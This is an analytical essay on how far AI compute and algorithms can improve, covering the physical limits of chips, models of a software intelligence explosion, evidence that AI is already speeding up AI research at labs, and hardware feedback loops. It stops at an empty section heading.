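*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough research note, converts Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit into operations per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases 8 bits. Forethought assumes 10 erasures per operation to allow for intermediate steps, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips manage about 10¹³, which is lower by a factor of three million, or about six and a half orders of magnitude.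 *Media Monitor* gives a similar figure, putting the energy use of present chips less than six orders of magnitude above Landauer's minimum.

No ordinary computer could use all of that room, because heat jostles atoms and can flip a bit by accident. The chance of this is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. At Landauer's minimum the chance is one half, which makes the bit useless. If a chip has 100 billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second, keeping errors to about one every two weeks requires E to be almost 90 times the minimum. Ho and colleagues likewise allow one or two orders of magnitude for reliability. An ordinary computer that throws this energy away at every switch therefore has four or five orders of magnitude left, rather than six and a half.

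Cooling the chip doesn't get around the limit. At a quarter of room temperature, each erasure releases a quarter as much heat, but even a perfect refrigerator uses three times that much energy to pump the heat out into the warm room, so the total energy used is the same as without cooling.

### Reversible and optical computers

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* contrasts two logic operations, NOT and AND. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be worked out from its output, and it can in principle run without releasing any heat. AND outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. Because AND loses that information, it must release some heat.

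Engineers can avoid the loss by keeping the inputs. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, X, Y and Z. It leaves X and Y unchanged and flips Z if X and Y are both 1. If Z starts at 0, it ends up as X AND Y, and applying the gate again restores the original bits. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible operations like this are enough for any computation. The leftover bits would soon fill the memory, but the computer can copy out its answer and then clear them by running the whole program backwards, which roughly doubles the number of steps.

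Reversible circuits must also run slowly to save energy. Charging a wire ten times as slowly wastes about a tenth as much energy, as long as the transistors don't leak much. But then it takes ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. At H100 prices, a buyer replacing one chip with ten would spend an extra $270,000 on chips to save about $2,700 on electricity. Reversible computing therefore makes economic sense only once chips are very cheap compared with the electricity they use.

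Prototypes of reversible logic have existed for decades. In 2000, Lloyd cited circuits from the 1980s and 1990s that lost considerably less energy than conventional ones. In October 2026, *Media Monitor* still listed reversible logic among the approaches researchers are pursuing, but Always Be Curious' account of imec's plans up to 2041 does not include it. Ho and colleagues leave it out of their estimate because it would require substantially redesigning the hardware.

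Optical links are closer to use. They carry data as light, which avoids charging long wires, and imec plans to bring them into the processor's package around 2030. Sending one bit off a chip electrically takes 1 to 10 picojoules, while a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15, so optical links could save a lot of energy. But they would save it only on moving data, because the arithmetic would still run on transistors. Ho and colleagues' limit also excludes analog chips, chips that calculate inside their memory, and carbon nanotube wiring. Any of these might beat the limit, but none has replaced the ordinary digital processor for AI.

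### Limits that are centuries away

Lloyd also calculated the maximum speed that physics allows a computer. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given energy can change from one distinguishable state to another. A computer with energy E can perform at most 2E / πħ operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. A one-kilogram computer has at most 9 × 10¹⁶ joules available, the energy from converting its entire mass (E = mc²). That allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, about 35 orders of magnitude more than an H100.

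This "ultimate laptop" would be a plasma at about a billion degrees. Removing its errors alone would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the sun. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored a bit on every atomic nucleus could still perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Lloyd calculated that Moore's law would take 250 years to reach the upper limit and thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long.

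In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman derive a limit on how much information a civilisation could ever process. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, distant galaxies are becoming permanently unreachable, and a civilisation could gather at most about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. The expansion also produces a faint background heat, and no computer can stay colder than this background without spending energy. Dividing the available energy by Landauer's minimum energy per bit at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. Reaching that total from a single bit takes about 400 doublings, or 600 years at 18 months each, which is the longest they think Moore's law could continue.

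These calculations prove that no kind of computing can grow exponentially forever. They don't help predict the next few decades, because other limits apply much sooner. If the ultimate laptop were a billion times slower than Lloyd calculated, it would still be 26 orders of magnitude faster than an H100, so no forecast for 2050 would change.

### Room outside the chip

Better chips are also only one way effective compute could grow. Forethought's estimates for the other ways are even rougher than its estimate for chips.

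| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Chips of the present kind | 2 |
| Chips at the Landauer limit (includes the 2 above) | 6 |
| More chips, powered from Earth | 5 |
| More chips, powered by all the sun's output | 14 |
| Better software | 12 |

The figure for chip production is based on energy supply. AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 300,000. Reaching that physical limit would mean covering much of the planet with solar panels, and people would probably object long before then.

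The software estimate compares AI training with human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, which is five orders of magnitude more. Forethought added another four to ten orders of magnitude of possible improvement because brains learn from poor data and evolution is unlikely to have found the best algorithms. The midpoint of the total is 12. But the first five depend on how much training a model needs to match a human. If the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4 were enough, that gap would be under three orders of magnitude and the midpoint would be about ten.

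On these figures, chip technology accounts for only 6 of the 23 orders of magnitude of room for growth available on Earth, so 17 would remain if chips never improved again. The software estimate would have to be far too high for chips to be the main source of room for growth. These figures don't show that anyone can achieve this growth quickly, or at all.

### From room to years

Past rates of improvement give a rough idea of how long further gains in chip efficiency could take. A 200-fold gain takes 7.6 doublings and a million-fold gain takes 19.9. Ho and colleagues report that the energy efficiency of GPUs at 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.7 years over the 15 years to 2023. The table compares this with other rates. The last two come from the figures for Nvidia's and TSMC's recent products.

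| Rate of improvement | Doubling time | Years to 200-fold | Years to a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers from 1946 to 2000 | 1.5 years | 11 | 30 |
| GPUs up to 2023 | 2.7 years | 21 | 54 |
| H100 to GB200, at 16 bits | 3.6 years | 27 | 72 |
| Smaller transistors alone, 3 nm to 2 nm | 5.8 years | 44 | 116 |

At the GPU rate, chips of the present kind would reach their limit, a 200-fold gain, around 2043, counting from the H100's release in 2022. This date depends more on the rate of improvement than on the exact limit. If only a 40-fold gain is possible, chips would reach the limit in 14 years, and if a 1,000-fold gain is possible, in 27. If chip designers run out of other tricks and can rely only on smaller transistors, the 200-fold gain would take more than twice as long.

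The present rate of progress has to end by these dates, but it will probably end sooner, because progress on an S-curve slows well before it reaches the limit. Still, two decades is a long time in AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast that hardware will become at most about 100 times more cost-efficient in 15 years. If energy efficiency kept improving at the GPU rate, it would rise 47-fold in that time and still be some way below silicon's limit.

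### Earlier predictions of the end

People have predicted the end of Moore's law many times, usually too early. In the early 2000s, the industry's own roadmap projected that leakage would dominate processors' power consumption by the end of the decade. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that leakage made up less than 2%, partly because manufacturers had moved to fin-shaped transistors, which leak far less. The 2015 edition of the roadmap predicted that shrinking transistors would stop making economic sense by 2021, according to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016).

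That second prediction was more accurate than it looks. TSMC has introduced two new generations since 2021, but the distance between gates has hardly changed, from 51 nanometres in its 5-nanometre process to 48 in imec's figures for 2 nanometres. Live in the Future estimates that transistors also stopped getting cheaper after 2022. The roadmap also expected manufacturers to keep raising density by stacking transistors vertically, which imec now plans for the 2030s.

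Optimistic forecasts have also been wrong. Around 2020, imec's *Five trends will shape future semiconductor technology landscape* forecast that transistor density would roughly follow Moore's law for another eight to ten years. In the five years to 2025, TSMC's density rose 2.1-fold, when Moore's law would have required 5.7-fold. imec's later dates have also slipped. An earlier roadmap put the 0.2-nanometre generation in 2039, according to PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive until*, and the current one puts it in 2041. Wccftech describes another version that puts it in 2043.

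The record supports neither side very well. Progress outlasted most predictions of its end, but it also slowed much more than the best-informed people expected.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far anyone can trust such trends. They took the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and pretended to stand at various points in the past. From each point they extended the recent trend and compared the result with what happened. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by a steady amount each year plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so forecasts get worse with distance:

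typical squared error ∝ τ + τ² / m

Here τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of years of data used. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in estimating the trend, and it is larger than the first when τ exceeds m. The real errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but they were larger than independent shocks would produce, because good years tend to follow good years. At long range, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

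The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year for nearly four decades. If that rate continued for another ten years, the cost would fall 148-fold. After correcting for runs of good and bad years, the typical error in this forecast is a factor of about three, so a fall of anywhere from 47-fold to 470-fold would be unsurprising. Over 20 years, the typical error grows to a factor of six.

Transistor prices after 2011 were far outside that range. In Live in the Future's figures, the price fell less than threefold in the next 11 years, while the old trend implies about 245-fold. That gap is more than three and a half times the typical error, which should happen by chance less than once in a thousand forecasts. The two sets of data don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. The method was inspired by transistors and works well for most technologies,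 but it failed here, probably because the trend itself had changed.

The 21 years in the table is uncertain. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically, and their formula gives a rough margin of error for chips if energy efficiency behaves as costs do. With 15 years of data and a doubling every 2.7 years, it forecasts a 170-fold improvement after 20 years, with a typical error of a factor of seven. Efficiency could easily be anywhere from 23 to 1,200 times its starting level, which is equivalent to reaching the forecast level eight years early or late. The upper end exceeds Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for silicon, and the formula does not account for physical limits.

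## Whether better software alone could sustain accelerating progress

If factories stopped making AI chips and the existing chips never wore out, AI could still improve through better algorithms. Forethought roughly estimates that about 12 orders of magnitude of such improvement remain possible. If AI systems did the research, each improvement would also enlarge the research workforce, which is Good's feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips. This would become a software intelligence explosion only if the workforce grew faster than new ideas became harder to find.

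### The feedback model

The usual model starts with a company that has a fixed number of chips and an AI that can do everything its human researchers can.

1. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of the AI. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, so does the number of AI researchers.
2. More researchers find the next improvement sooner.
3. Each improvement takes more research than the last, because the easy ones come first.

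The outcome depends on a number called the returns to research effort, r. It counts how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles:

algorithmic efficiency ∝ (total research)^r

Call each doubling of the total a round. Going from 1 unit of research to 2 takes 1 unit, going from 2 to 4 takes 2, and going from 4 to 8 takes 4, so every round takes twice as much work as the one before. But after each round the workforce is also 2^r times as large. Therefore:

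length of next round = length of this round × 2 / 2^r

Rounds of software improvement get shorter only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles algorithmic efficiency. This means that r, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once, must be above 1.

With returns of 0.7, efficiency rises 1.62-fold per round, so each round takes 23% longer than the last. With returns of 1.3, efficiency rises 2.46-fold and each round takes 19% less time. The table shows the results if the first round takes a year.

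| Returns | First three rounds, in months | Time for ten rounds | Efficiency after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 14.8, 18.2 | 30 years | 128 times |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | 1,024 times |
| 1.3 | 12, 9.7, 7.9 | 4.7 years | 8,192 times |

If returns stayed at 1.3, infinitely many rounds would fit into 5.3 years. But software has limits, so returns would eventually fall below 1, and progress would then stop accelerating.

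Returns below 1 rule out self-sustaining acceleration but still allow a large burst of progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI matches experts at about today's running costs, a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If the research workforce became 100 times as productive overnight, every round in the table would take a hundredth of the time. Even with returns of 0.7, efficiency would then rise 128-fold in under four months before progress became very slow.

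That calculation leaves out most of what would slow a real company down. Researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, experiments need chips, and training runs can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another.

### Estimates of the returns

Economists estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research. If efficiency doubles every eight months and total research doubles every ten months, efficiency doubles 1.25 times for each doubling of research, so r is 1.25.

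*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. For computer vision, another study estimated a halving time of nine months, with a range of 4 to 25.

Running a finished model has become cheaper too, which matters more for the number of AI researchers a company can run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on difficult tests fell five- to tenfold a year for the best-value models. Some of that came from competition and cheaper hardware. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked at models that anyone can download, because sellers can't charge much of a markup on them, and divided out the fall in hardware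 prices, which left a gain of about 3× a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, are worth a further 3× a year.

Research input has grown at a similar pace. Staff at leading AI companies have increased about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded from such data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli (2026), in a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their estimate of r as between 1 and 4. In a follow-up, Davidson and Houlden estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, while an estimate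 for chess programs was 0.83. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between about 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the efficiency gain needed to reach that speed depends heavily on r. In the simple model, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to efficiency raised to the power 1 − 1/r. Growing ten times as fast would therefore take a 130-fold gain in efficiency if r is 1.9 and a million-fold gain if r is 1.2. The million-fold gain would use up half the room that Forethought thinks software has.

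Estimates based on staff numbers are also probably too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. As companies hired more staff, they also bought far more computation for experiments, and some of the progress must have come from that. If half of the progress did, an estimate of 1.3 would fall to 0.65.

### If experiments need chips

A million AI researchers with no chips left for experiments might get little done. How much a shortage of chips would slow research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra researchers can make up for missing computation.

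The table gives an example in which researchers and chips start out equally important. Only the number of researchers then increases.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times as many researchers | With a million times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 |

If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that adding researchers cannot raise. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that an explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this fairly implausible, because even a fixed team of humans would then have set off an explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires r to exceed 1, as before. If it is exactly 1, and researchers and chips are equally important, r has to exceed 2.

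Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Researchers' pay rose while computation became cheaper, and a company that can easily replace researchers with computation should respond by using much more computation per employee. A 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computation went with a 2.58% rise in research computation per employee, so the estimated elasticity is 2.58. On this model, a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

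The second model assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models. Those models grew so fast that an experiment of that size became more expensive, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies did not respond by replacing experiments with researchers, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and a software intelligence explosion can't happen.

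The data aren't good enough to show which model is right. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for most companies' research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption matters most for the second model, because it means that the number of large experiments a company can run never changes. Only headcount then varies, which makes it hard to learn whether companies trade experiments for researchers. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

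Eth and Davidson think there are ways around the bottleneck. One is that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. In Whitfill and Wu's second model they don't, because better algorithms also make the leading model more powerful, and experiments have to keep up with it. A company could avoid this by training its main models with less computation as algorithms improved, which would free chips for experiments, but then it would get more AI researchers without getting better ones.

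Researchers could also learn to predict from small experiments what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that some such predictions already succeed, though small experiments might reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. If AI systems became steadily better at making such predictions, researchers could run more useful experiments on each chip, and the limit on progress would rise.

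### More researchers and better researchers

In the feedback model, AI researchers are also interchangeable, so enough copies of a weak AI can do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much AI gets done per unit of computation on the tasks it can do. Progress in only one of them is not enough:

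- If AI becomes ever more efficient at 90% of the tasks, the humans doing the other 10% hold everything up.
- If AI learns more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

Each has its own returns, and both have to be above 1 for an explosion.

Tadepalli combines four estimates of algorithmic progress and finds that AI efficiency grew about 2.5× a year, while research staff grew almost as fast. This puts the efficiency returns to research at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At the central estimate, each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the factor of 2 needed for sustained progress.

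For capability, the estimate relies on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. Given the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work humans still do. If humans did half the work, one doubling would cut their share to 20% and a second would cut it to 8%. Some of the growth in horizons came from more training compute, so Tadepalli counts only the 46% of growth that Whitfill and colleagues attributed to algorithms. The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

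Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

The speed of efficiency progress affected the simulated outcomes most. Of the fifth of simulations with the fastest progress, 85% ended in an explosion, while none of the slowest fifth did.

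Tadepalli's model also leaves out the main worry about a fixed stock of chips, which is that too few would be available for training and experiments. It uses chips only to run AI researchers, so such a shortage can't stop progress. If Whitfill and Wu's second model were right, none of Tadepalli's simulations would have ended in an explosion. The model also omits a way that an explosion could happen. It counts better-than-human judgement about which research to pursue only as higher efficiency, so it can't represent an explosion driven by that judgement.

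### Algorithms that need scale

The estimates of efficiency progress that Tadepalli combined differ by a factor of more than ten. The lowest comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), an attempt to explain an earlier finding that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

One study removed the improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and found that most had raised its efficiency by less than a factor of two. A transformer with all the tested improvements was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate effects predicts 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates for inventions the study didn't test, the total gain was less than a factor of 100.

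Most of the missing progress seems to come from inventions that save more computation in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extended these trends to the computation used for notable models in 2023, with the following breakdown.

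| Source of progress | Efficiency gain by 2023 | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | yes |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | yes |
| Other improvements | 2.6 times | no |
| All together | about 3,360 times | |

On a logarithmic scale, the two sources that grow with scale account for 88% of the progress. For a tiny model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms might have become only about 20 times as efficient over the whole period, while Moore's law would bring a 32-fold gain in ten years.

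Part of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may come from growing compute. Suppose a company trains ever larger models with the same algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its algorithmic efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a plain transformer. If compute stopped growing, this apparent progress would stop too.

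New inventions might also become harder to find. An algorithm that works very well at large scale can look mediocre in a small experiment, or even worse than the existing algorithm. Researchers who can't run larger experiments than before might reject it.

If only the gains that don't depend on scale continued, software progress would be very slow. A 2.6-fold gain over 11 years is about 9% a year. Dividing this by the growth in research staff gives returns of about 0.1, so each doubling of research would make AI only 7% more efficient, which is far too little for an explosion.

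But software could still improve if the stock of chips stopped growing, because that stock is already large. The gain from switching to transformers depends on how much computation a company uses, not on whether that amount is growing. A company that had owned the chips of 2023 in 2012 and never bought another could have had the full 352-fold gain as soon as someone invented the transformer. Grok 4 took almost 40,000 times as much computation to train as the 2023 models in the table. If chip production stopped now, researchers could still look for inventions that work at that scale. However, the gains from old inventions would no longer grow as computation increased, and researchers would lose the chance to find inventions that work only at still larger scales.

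The figure of 352 is also extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, so small errors in the measured trends could change it a lot. The earlier study attributed only about a fifth of the total progress on a logarithmic scale to the transformer, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% to it. Their analysis ends in 2023, before companies trained models to reason. They cite an estimate that this change was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, though reasoning models cost more to run.

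### How much AI already speeds up AI research

By autumn 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of the work at the companies that develop it. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI was writing over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

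These figures don't show how much faster research has become, because the parts that AI can't speed up still take as long as before. Thomas Kwa of METR makes a similar argument about Anthropic's code output, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

The most detailed attempt to measure the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval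 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

METR reports finding no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the removed material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

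The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

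The size of a research speed-up doesn't show whether it compounds. A company that automates part of its research gets a speed-up even if its returns are 0.7, which is too low for a self-sustaining loop. Evidence of such a loop would be a speed-up that kept growing while the company's chips stayed the same. Anthropic's spending on computation was growing fourfold a year, so added hardware could explain some of any growth in its speed-up.

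Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the report's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for explosive progress afterwards. Anthropic's research labour, including its AI systems, had grown faster than before, and progress had doubled in speed even though the company's computing power was growing no faster. Davidson argues that this rules out the strictest bottleneck views, which hold that extra labour makes little difference without extra chips, but that bottlenecks could still appear later.

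The elasticity table shows how that could happen. At an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can never more than double. A workforce six times as large would bring a 1.7-fold speed-up, and further growth would add very little. A company that observed a 1.7-fold speed-up might therefore be close to the ceiling. Davidson also notes that much algorithmic progress might depend on growing scale, which can't be tested against Anthropic's experience because its scale was growing. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

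At Google DeepMind, too, AI helps scientists to design, train and debug its successors. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in November 2026 that this was a major factor in its growing capabilities and had contributed to a faster release schedule. This is the company's own account rather than an outside measurement, and more frequent releases may not mean faster progress, because each release could contain a smaller improvement.

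The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is faster than Tadepalli assumed and would raise the capability returns from 3.45 to about 4.1. But METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Longer time horizons on programming tasks may not help AI do tasks that require judgement. If they don't, Tadepalli's capability returns are too high.

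A software intelligence explosion would depend most on AI's ability to invent better algorithms, and the evidence for that ability is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work, yet GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If most progress comes from rare inventions like the transformer, AI that excels at small improvements could speed up research considerably but still leave the largest gains to people.

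## Whether AI could speed up hardware progress itself

Progress in chips slowed while people were doing nearly all the research. If AI could do that research, it might restore the old pace or exceed it, and the better chips would then run more AI researchers. This loop resembles the one in software, except that each round requires manufacturing new chips. Its speed depends on how much research each improvement takes and how long the chips take to make.

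### How much research Moore's law took

Keeping Moore's law going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, according to Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They treat growth as the product of two things:

growth rate of density = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing companies' spending on chip research by the pay of a skilled worker. This number grew by about 7% a year from 1971 to 2014, doubling roughly every ten years and ending 18 times as high. Transistor density grew at a fairly steady rate over the same period, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to that growth rate at the end as at the start.

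One could read this as a warning, because no industry can keep adding 7% more researchers every year. If the number of researchers stopped growing and density still depended on total past research as it did in those decades, ten doublings of density would take about 42 years instead of 20.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a reply to an earlier version of the paper, objects to the word "harder". That draft put the number of researchers at 25 times its early 1970s level, while chips had become about 32 million times as dense. Each researcher was therefore adding over a million times as much density as one in the early 1970s. On this view, exponential growth was never the natural expectation, so it isn't surprising that sustaining it takes more people.

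The same data can also be read more optimistically. Research effort doubled about four times in those 43 years, while density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of research brought about five doublings of density. Forethought gives a similar figure for computing speed per dollar. For software, most central estimates of this return lie between 0.8 and 1.9, so research labour seems to have achieved far more in hardware.

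The figure of five is probably too high for an AI workforce, because it counts all research spending, including laboratories and equipment, and AI would supply only the thinking. Returns also seem to have fallen. TSMC's density has doubled only every 4.7 years since 2020. If research effort still grows by 7% a year, density doubles 2.2 times for each doubling of research. That is still well above 1, the level at which a feedback loop starts to accelerate.

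Taken literally, though, the old relationship leads to absurd predictions. If AI made the research workforce 100 times as productive overnight, density would double in about eight days, which is less time than a factory needs to make a test chip.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

Chip designers have always used computers, but faster computers speed up their work only to a limited extent. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from 2018, a decade ahead of their own. He thinks it would be badly wrong to expect Moore's law to run ten times as fast, because the engineers would still think at human speed.

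That changes if AI does the engineering. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a simple version of an idea from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI does all the work of keeping Moore's law going, and the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. As in Chalmers's speed explosion, each doubling halves the time to the next, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

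Solomonoff's own model was more detailed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the price of computing halved every four years, and that AI researchers had to be bought:

yearly increase in c = R × x

growth rate of x = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending, and A is set so that the human community alone would halve the price of computing every four years. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all the human computer scientists have. Solomonoff calculated that c would then become infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending, it would take 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. Cutting spending by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long because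 most of the growth comes from the feedback between c and x.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost about $10,000 forty years later, or roughly $30,000 in 2025 money. This looks reasonable, since it falls between the late-2025 costs of about $1,200 based on Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed and $240,000 based on Kurzweil's. Ten thousand such machines would then match the computer science community. Assuming spending of $10 million a year, Solomonoff put the "infinity point" 11 years later, around 2036. His forecast also depended on having the right software, and he thought a general theory of problem solving might take from one to 50 years.

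He didn't believe in the infinity, which he took as a sign that the equations would break down. He expected the community's capacity to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. It had done so only because of radically new technologies, and for those that nobody had yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

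His second equation also assumes that a community of a given size always takes the same time to halve the price, which Bloom and colleagues' findings contradict. The table corrects the simple version for this, assuming that the AI engineers' speed doubles whenever density does.

| Extra research each doubling needs | First three doublings, in years | Speed becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4 years |
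| 14%, as from 1971 to 2014 | 2, 1.1, 0.7 | 4.7 years |
| 37%, as since 2020 | 4.7, 3.2, 2.2 | 15 years |
| 100% | 2, 2, 2 | never |

The decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found would therefore hardly slow this loop. Each doubling needs 14% more research than the last, but the researchers have become 100% faster. Even the recent, much worse figures would only delay the result. The assumption that researchers double in speed is optimistic now that smaller transistors use only a little less power and have stopped getting cheaper. A bigger flaw in the calculation is that it requires chips to be designed, manufactured and installed in data centres within weeks, then hours, then seconds.

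### How quickly the rounds would have to shrink

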